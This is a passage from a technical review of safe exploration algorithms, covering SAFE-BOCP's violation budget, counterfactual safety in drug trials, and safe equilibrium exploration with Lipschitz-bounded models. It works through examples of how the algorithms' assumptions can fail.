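where e is 1 if the setting was unsafe and 0 otherwise, a is an internal target slightly below α, and η determines the size of the adjustments. The score then sets the width of the band. If D is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm certifies every setting whose predicted value is above the threshold. As D rises from 0 to 1, β grows without limit. Once D reaches 1, β is infinite and only the seed remains certified.

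The guarantee follows from that last rule. A violation can happen only while D is below 1, and it raises D by η(1 − a), so D never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). Apart from its starting value D₁, D equals η times the difference between the number of violations so far and a times the number of experiments. A ceiling on D is therefore a ceiling on the number of violations. Zhang and colleagues choose

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − D₁)/η)/(T − 1),

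which makes that ceiling exactly αT. The argument doesn't use the kernel, a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant, and the function can have any shape. It does require a seed that is truly safe and a machine that can return to the seed after a failure.

With 50 experiments, a limit of 30%, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, a is about 0.276. A violation raises D by 1.45 and a safe experiment lowers it by 0.55. If the first experiment is unsafe, D rises to 1.45 and the learner has to go back to the seed. The safe experiment there lowers D to 0.90, which gives β = 1.6. A second safe experiment lowers β to 0.45, and a third returns it to 0.

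So the learner can regain its freedom partly by repeating an experiment at the seed, which provides little new information about the dangerous settings. Safe experiments can also push the score D below 0, which leaves room for later violations. Ten safe experiments in a row take D from 0 to −5.5. The learner can then have three violations in a row while β stays at 0, because D is still negative after the third. The total remains within the limit of 15, but the rule doesn't prevent clusters of violations.

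The limit also cannot be zero. Over 50 experiments, a limit of 1% would allow only half a violation. The formula would then give a negative value for a, so D would rise even after safe experiments, and a single violation would exceed the limit. The method must therefore allow at least one failure. This may be acceptable for film recommendations or for chemical trials that waste only some material, but not for a drone that one crash would destroy.

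If the safety readings are noisy, the learner can't be sure which experiments were unsafe. A second version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts an experiment as a violation unless its reading is above the threshold by a margin ω. The algorithm sets ω so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, noise hides no violations during the whole run. For 25 experiments, δ = 10% and normally distributed noise, ω is about 2.6 standard deviations. The share of unsafe experiments is then at most α with probability at least 90%.

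This version needs a valid limit on how often the noise is large, much as LoSBO needs E. Engineers can estimate that limit from separate noise samples, but the guarantee is then slightly weaker. The margin can also make the algorithm too restrictive. If even the seed's readings usually fall below ω, they count as violations and the learner stays at the seed.

### Tests with a wrong kernel and a wrong norm

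Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with a version of SafeOpt on an artificial constraint function whose RKHS norm they knew. In one noiseless test of 50 experiments, they gave both algorithms a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt's share of unsafe experiments was above 30% for a considerable part of the run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its set limit of 30% throughout. SAFE-BOCP also found a better setting, reaching 97.5% of the true optimum compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

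They then varied the norm bound in runs of 20 experiments, with SAFE-BOCP's violation limit set at 10%. With the correct kernel and a large enough norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the optimum, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5%. If the bound was too small or the kernel was wrong, SafeOpt lost its guarantee and violated the constraint too often. SAFE-BOCP doesn't use a norm bound, and its violation rate stayed below 10% with either kernel. With the wrong kernel it reached about 87.5% of the optimum, slightly more than with the correct one.

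These tests confirm that SAFE-BOCP's guarantee holds under errors that invalidate SafeOpt's. But SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations, while SAFE-BOCP is allowed to use up a budget of them. When SafeOpt's assumptions hold, it is the safer choice.

With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt was less safe with a more accurate sensor. It met the noisy safety requirement only when the noise was large, because its formula for β then widens the band. SAFE-BOCP met the requirement at every noise level.

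Zhang and colleagues also repeated Sui and colleagues' film test, with 100 recommendations for each of ten users. A recommendation counted as a violation if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. The RKHS norm of a user's film preferences is unknown, so they gave SafeOpt a norm bound of 3, and it failed to avoid violations. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of violations within each limit they set.

The score D is crude evidence about the GP. A run of violations shows that the band is too narrow at the settings the learner chose, but not whether the kernel, the noise or the length scale is the cause. This evidence also comes only from violations. The rescaling on held-out data in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* needs no violations, but that method's guarantee still depends on an assumed norm bound.

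### Safety compared with a standard treatment

Sometimes the learner can't observe a violation even after the experiment. A new drug for high blood pressure might count as safe if each patient does almost as well on it as on the standard drug, but nobody sees how a patient would have done on the drug they didn't take. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to this situation.

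Before the trial, researchers collect data from patients on the standard treatment. They use part of the data to train a predictor and the rest to measure its errors. From these errors they compute an upper limit that a patient's unseen outcome on the standard treatment should exceed with probability at most ε. The algorithm counts a violation if the new treatment's result falls short of this limit by more than an agreed tolerance. Because the limit can be wrong, the algorithm lowers the permitted violation rate from α to (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the permitted rate is about 4%. With four estimated quantities at 1% each, it is only about 1%.

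The extension again relies on an assumption about the world, that the earlier patients are comparable to those in the trial or that the researchers know how to reweight their data. For example, if the data come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, they have to correct for age. Avery and colleagues found that the method's coverage got worse as the weights became less accurate. With suitable weights, it kept violations below the limit in a simulated chemical reaction and in film recommendations. The algorithm overcounted violations, so it was somewhat too cautious. With a small tolerance, it often fell back on the standard treatment.

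Avery and colleagues warn that limiting the rate of violations isn't enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. The rate doesn't distinguish between a patient who does slightly worse than they would have on the standard drug and one who is seriously harmed.

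## How far safe exploration can refine its own model

LoSBO's safety depends on a slope limit and a noise limit. Yang and colleagues ask how much of the truly safe region a learner can find using a slope limit if it tries everything it can safely try and draws every conclusion the data allow. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), treats the safe set and the model as two parts of one problem.

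### Feasible zones and uncertain models

SEE is for deterministic systems, in which action u in state x always leads to the same next state, f(x, u). The learner doesn't know f. It may start an experiment in any state, but it can't stop one just before a failure, so each action must leave it a safe way to continue indefinitely.

An uncertain model assigns each state-action pair a set of possible next states, called the transition set. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state obeys the safety constraint and every possible next state also belongs to a pair in the zone, so the learner always has another permitted action. The union of all feasible zones is the maximum feasible zone, which serves as the certified safe set.

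Each round of SEE has two steps. The first computes the maximum feasible zone under the current model. For each pair, the program finds N, the number of steps until a violation if the learner acts as well as possible and the environment always picks the worst next state in the transition set. The pair's danger value G is γᴺ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, or zero if no violation ever happens. With γ = 0.9, a violation two steps away gives 0.81 and one 20 steps away gives 0.12. For states that obey the constraint, these values satisfy

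G(x, u) = γ · max G(x′, u′), with u′ chosen to minimise G and x′ the worst state in the transition set.

The program applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle. The pairs with G = 0 form the zone.

In the second step, the learner tries every pair in the zone and prunes the model. Inside the zone, each transition set shrinks to the single next state observed. Outside the zone, SEE keeps a possible next state only if some function with Lipschitz constant L passes through it and through a member of the transition set at every other pair. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) describes how each measured pair confines the next state of an untried pair to a ball around the measured next state, with a radius of L times the distance between the two pairs. Only next states in all the balls remain possible.

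Yang and colleagues call the result the least uncertain model. They prove that the transition sets never grow and the zones never shrink. With finitely many states and actions, the process therefore reaches an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and more data from it would not reduce the model's uncertainty.

### Why expansion needs a link between inside and outside

Most methods of safe exploration assume some kind of continuity without proving that they need it. Yang and colleagues supply much of the missing argument. Suppose the learner has the maximum zone under its current model and measures every pair in it, but the transition sets of the pairs outside it stay the same. For a group of outside pairs to join the zone, their transition sets would have to lie within the states of the zone and the group. Those sets haven't changed, so the group would already have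 qualified, and the zone wouldn't have been the maximum. The zone can therefore grow only if the data rule out a possible next state for some pair outside it.

To learn about places it hasn't visited, the learner needs an assumption that connects them with places it has. If an untried state-action pair could lead to any outcome, data from elsewhere would rule out nothing there, and the learner could never expand its first zone. Yang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, but other assumptions would work too. In their train example, Feng and colleagues assumed that the train responded to commands in the same way everywhere, which let it learn about distant track.

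### Where the process stops

A simple example is a machine whose state is a whole number, with states below −10 or above 10 unsafe. At each step, its controller halves the state and rounds towards zero, so 5 leads to 2 and 3 leads to 1. Every state from −10 to 10 is truly safe. Neighbouring states lead to states that differ by at most 1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The learner has information about the machine's behaviour only for states from −2 to 2.

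Suppose the engineers set L = 2. The machine goes from 2 to 1, so from 3 it can only go to a state between −1 and 3. By symmetry, the same argument applies to −3, so the zone expands to cover −3 to 3. The learner measures at the new states and repeats the process until it has certified the whole range.

With L = 3, the next state from 3 could be anything from −2 to 4. State 4 is outside the zone, and from there the machine might go as far as 7, so exploration never gets beyond the seed. The learner's caution is justified on its own assumptions, because its data also fit a machine that goes from 3 to 4, then to 7, and then out of the safe range. Exploration would have continued if the learner had known one more state on each side of the seed, because it would have known that the machine goes from 3 to 1 and so can go no higher than 4 from state 4.

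The equilibrium can thus fall far short of the truly safe zone, and how far depends on the constant and the seed. As with SafeOpt, exploration also can't reach safe areas separate from the seed unless it starts again in each one.

Prajapat and colleagues define two sets of policies that could show how much a learner might be missing. The first contains the policies that are safe under every remaining model, and the second contains those that are safe under at least one. If the true system is among the models, the truly safe policies include all of the first set and lie within the second, apart from the paper's safety margin. An SEE learner could compare zones in the same way. On the halving machine with L = 3, the cautious zone runs from −2 to 2 and the optimistic one from −10 to 10. This difference would show that the learner may have stopped early, but not whether it had.

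### Three simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues first tested SEE on a double integrator, a body whose velocity changes with each push and whose position changes with its velocity. The position had to stay between −20 and 20 and the velocity between −15 and 15. Pushes ranged from −2 to 2, and all values were whole numbers. Each initial transition set contained every grid state within a distance of 2 from the true next state, except near the resting point, where the model was exact.

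By direct count, 2,499 state-action pairs are truly safe, and the learner can certify 21 of them at the start. The true Lipschitz constant is √3, or about 1.73. The table shows the results for four assumed values of this constant.

| Assumed constant | Rounds | Pairs certified | Share of the truly safe zone | False next states left per pair outside that zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 2,499 | 100% | 5.6 |
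| 1.90 | 10 | 2,499 | 100% | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 27 | 1.08% | 12.0 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 21 | 0.84% | 12.0 |

Overestimating L by 10% added two rounds, but overestimating it by 15% left the learner with almost nothing beyond its seed. The grid probably explains this abrupt collapse. When a pair one grid step away has been measured, a next state remains possible if it is within L of the measured result. Grid states can be 0, 1, 1.41 or 2 apart, with no distances in between, so an L of 1.73 or 1.90 leaves the same nine states possible, while an L of 2.00 leaves four more. On another system, the margin for error could be much wider or narrower than 10%.

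The size of the region where the model was exact mattered just as much. When the constant was correct but the model was exact only for the resting state without a push, the learner certified that single pair and stopped. When the exact region covered states and pushes within 1 of rest, the learner certified 0.44% of the safe zone. Extending the region to states within 2 let it certify the whole zone. The initial uncertainty outside this region had less effect. Raising the radius of the transition sets from 1 to 10 increased the number of rounds from 3 to 11, but the learner still found every safe pair.

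On a pendulum, SEE stopped after 14 rounds with 52.05% of the safe zone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the true equilibrium may be smaller than the safe zone, or that their program, which prunes only approximately, may have stopped short of the equilibrium. Starting with a larger exact region raised the share to 62.71%, so limited initial knowledge caused part of the shortfall. The task had an overall constant and separate constants for the effects of the state and the action. Raising the overall constant from 3 to 4 cut the share to 8.55%, and raising the action constant from 2 to 3 cut it to 9.88%. Raising the state constant from 3 to 4 made no difference.

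In the third task, a unicycle moving at constant speed had to steer around a rectangular obstacle. This task had no exact region. Exploration began at the far edge of the grid, where the unicycle was already past the obstacle and heading away from it, and worked back towards the obstacle. After 10 rounds, SEE had found 95.78% of the safe zone.

None of the tasks led to a violation, but Yang and colleagues built the double integrator's initial model around the true next states, so the model was certain to contain them. That test confirms that the program works when the theorem's conditions hold, but it doesn't show how SEE performs when the initial model is false.

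The double integrator also shows that the learner can find the complete zone without a complete model. With the correct constant, it had found every safe pair, yet 5.6 false next states per pair remained outside the zone. These do no harm, because those pairs are unsafe anyway. But false next states also remained outside the pendulum's incomplete zone (24.9 per pair), so the learner can't tell from leftover uncertainty alone whether it has found every safe pair.

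### Lowering the constant

Engineers seldom know the true constant. Yang and colleagues advise them to start with an overestimate and lower it gradually until they find a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. This advice is hard to follow because engineers can't tell when they have reached the true value unless they already know it.

The size of the zone is a poor guide to whether the constant is still valid. A lower constant rules out more next states, so it tends to enlarge the zone even when the constant is too low. On the double integrator, lowering the constant from 2.50 to 2.00 and then to 1.90 raises the number of certified pairs from 21 to 27 and then to 2,499. The constant is still valid at 1.90, but a jump caused by going below the true constant would look the same.

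Without noise, the steepest slope between two measured pairs is a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. For the double integrator, this limit equals the true constant before exploration begins. One known pair has position 0, velocity −1 and push −1, and leads to position −1 and velocity −2. Another has position 1, velocity 1 and no push, and leads to position 2 and velocity 1. The pairs are 2.449 apart and their next states 4.243 apart, which gives a slope of 1.732. The limit is exact this early because the system is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere. An engineer who knew the system was linear could work out the dynamics directly, without a Lipschitz constant.

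Suppose the halving machine has a fault that sends it from 6 to 11, out of the safe range. It still goes from 5 to 2, so the true constant is now at least 9. A learner with L = 9 stays at its seed. If the engineers lower L to 2, the learner certifies every state up to 5, and the steepest slope it measures is 1. It then calculates that the next state from 6 lies between 0 and 4, tries 6, and sends the machine out of the safe range. Up to state 5, the readings are identical to those from the healthy machine, so no stopping rule based on them can be right for both machines. The two machines are like candidate models that no safe action can tell apart.

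The same limit appears in statistics. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies noisy simulations and points out that an upper bound on the constant can't be estimated unless every setting has been sampled. A lower confidence bound can be estimated as the smallest constant for which some function fits the readings well enough. Allowing a higher error rate raises this bound, so it exceeds the true constant more often. Keslin sets out to prove that the bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled settings grows, but this convergence requires settings drawn from the whole space of interest. On the faulty machine, a safe learner's estimate would approach 1.

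Yang and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the constant, based on extreme value theory. The engineers repeatedly draw random batches of transition pairs from an existing dataset and record the steepest slope in each batch. They then fit a distribution to these maxima and use its upper end point as the constant. This estimate can exceed every slope in the data, which is an improvement on taking the largest one. But it is still extrapolated from those slopes, and if the data come from safe operation, they contain no evidence of the slide at 6.

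When readings are noisy, the smallest slope limit that the data don't refute depends on the assumed noise. Milanese and Novara compute this limit for each noise allowance. A larger allowance permits a smaller slope limit, so the results form a boundary between refuted and unrefuted combinations of the two. Engineers choose an unrefuted combination, guided by what they know about their instruments and by slopes estimated from a fitted model.

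Other recent methods also assume the Lipschitz constant is known, as Murali and colleagues do. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) aims to design safe experiments that enlarge a safe set, and it assumes that engineers know at least one Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

### When the initial model does not contain the truth

Even a correct constant isn't enough for SEE's guarantee. The initial model must also contain the true dynamics. Yang and colleagues suggest building it from generous ranges for physical quantities such as mass and friction, or from a GP or a group of neural networks whose error bands engineers have calibrated on existing data. They accept that the model may still miss the truth, and offer a weaker condition under which the system stays safe. For every pair (x, u),

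max over x̃ in the transition set of min over u′ of G(x̃, u′) ≥ min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′).

The left side is the danger of the worst next state in the transition set, and the right side is the danger of the true next state. The model can be wrong about what will happen, provided its worst case is at least as dangerous as what actually happens. (The paper's sentence introducing the formula states the comparison backwards.) The half-brakes model from the section on candidate models was false but safe in the same way.

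If G is the danger value the learner has computed from its model, safety requires even less. For a certified pair, the left side is 0, so the condition requires the true next state to have a danger value of 0 too, which means it lies in the zone. The learner doesn't use uncertified pairs, so errors about them do no immediate harm.

The learner can't check this condition in advance, because the right side contains the true next state. It can easily check a pair it has already tried, but the only direct way to check a pair it has just certified and not yet tried is to try it, without knowing whether that is safe.

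Even if the condition holds at the start, pruning can make it fail later. Suppose a road ends 3 metres either side of its centre. For some untried steering command, the initial model allows the car either to stay in the centre or to end up 5 metres to the right. In reality, it would end up 4 metres to the left. The model is wrong, but the learner avoids the command because one of the predicted outcomes is off the road. It then tries a similar command, and the car stays in the centre. Under the correct Lipschitz constant, the results of the two commands can differ by at most 4 metres, which rules out 5 metres to the right. Only the centre remains, so the learner certifies the command, tries it, and drives off the left side of the road. The constant and the measurement were both correct, but together they removed the false prediction that alone had kept the learner safe.

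### Contradictions that pruning could reveal

SEE's pruning step could produce evidence against its own assumptions. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so what follows is inferred from their definitions and pseudocode.

When the learner tries a newly certified pair, the simplest check would be whether the observed next state is in the old transition set. SEE replaces the set with that state without checking. Suppose the learner has just certified state 3 of the halving machine with L = 2, and predicts a next state between −1 and 3. If the machine goes to −2 instead, the prediction was false, but the machine is still safe because −2 is in the zone. The learner could stop there and go back to its seed.

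SEE also never compares measured transitions with one another, only untried pairs with the rest of the model. In this example, the machine goes from 2 to 1 and from 3 to −2. That is a slope of 3, so the assumed constant of 2 is too small. Pruning at state 4 wouldn't reveal the conflict. The measurement at 2 puts the state after 4 between −3 and 5, and the measurement at 3 puts it between −4 and 0. The states from −3 to 0 satisfy both limits, so the algorithm would keep using a constant that its own measurements contradict.

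The third possible contradiction occurs when pruning leaves a transition set empty. Suppose the initial model predicts that the machine goes from state 3 to somewhere between 6 and 8, but the reading at state 2 allows only −1 to 3. No transitions are left, so the learner can tell, without going to state 3, that either the constant or the initial model is wrong.

Taken literally, SEE's definitions permit untried actions when this warning appears. A pair belongs to a feasible zone if every state in its transition set is in the zone, and an empty set always meets that condition. If no function fits the whole model, exact pruning also deletes every other possible next state outside the zone. Every untried pair whose state obeys the constraint would then count as safe, much as an empty list of models permits every action in Fulton and Platzer's method.

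The program that Yang and colleagues ran evidently handles empty sets differently. The double integrator's initial model includes only next states on the grid, so a pair that carries the body far beyond the edge has an empty set from the start. If the program had certified those pairs, the learner would have begun with far more than 21. The program seems to treat them as unsafe, which is right. But if it also treats a pair as unsafe when pruning has emptied its set, it blocks that pair and continues without reporting that its assumptions have failed.

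The approximate pruning can also miss a contradiction. Exact pruning amounts to the clique problem, which has no known efficient solution. SEE therefore uses a faster approximate rule that deletes a next state only if some other pair has no possible next state close enough to it. Even this rule can take up to N³M³ operations for N pairs with at most M next states each. For the double integrator, with 6,355 pairs and 13 next states, that is up to about 560 trillion operations.

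The faster rule never deletes anything that exact pruning would keep, so it errs on the side of caution if the assumptions are true. But it compares only two pairs at a time, so it can miss a contradiction among three. For example, three untried pairs could be equally far from one another, each with two possible next states at a different pair of opposite corners of a regular hexagon. Suppose the Lipschitz constant allows the next states of any two pairs to be at most one side of the hexagon apart. Each corner has a neighbour belonging to each of the other two pairs, so the faster rule deletes nothing. Yet no three corners are all within one side of each other, so no function fits the model.
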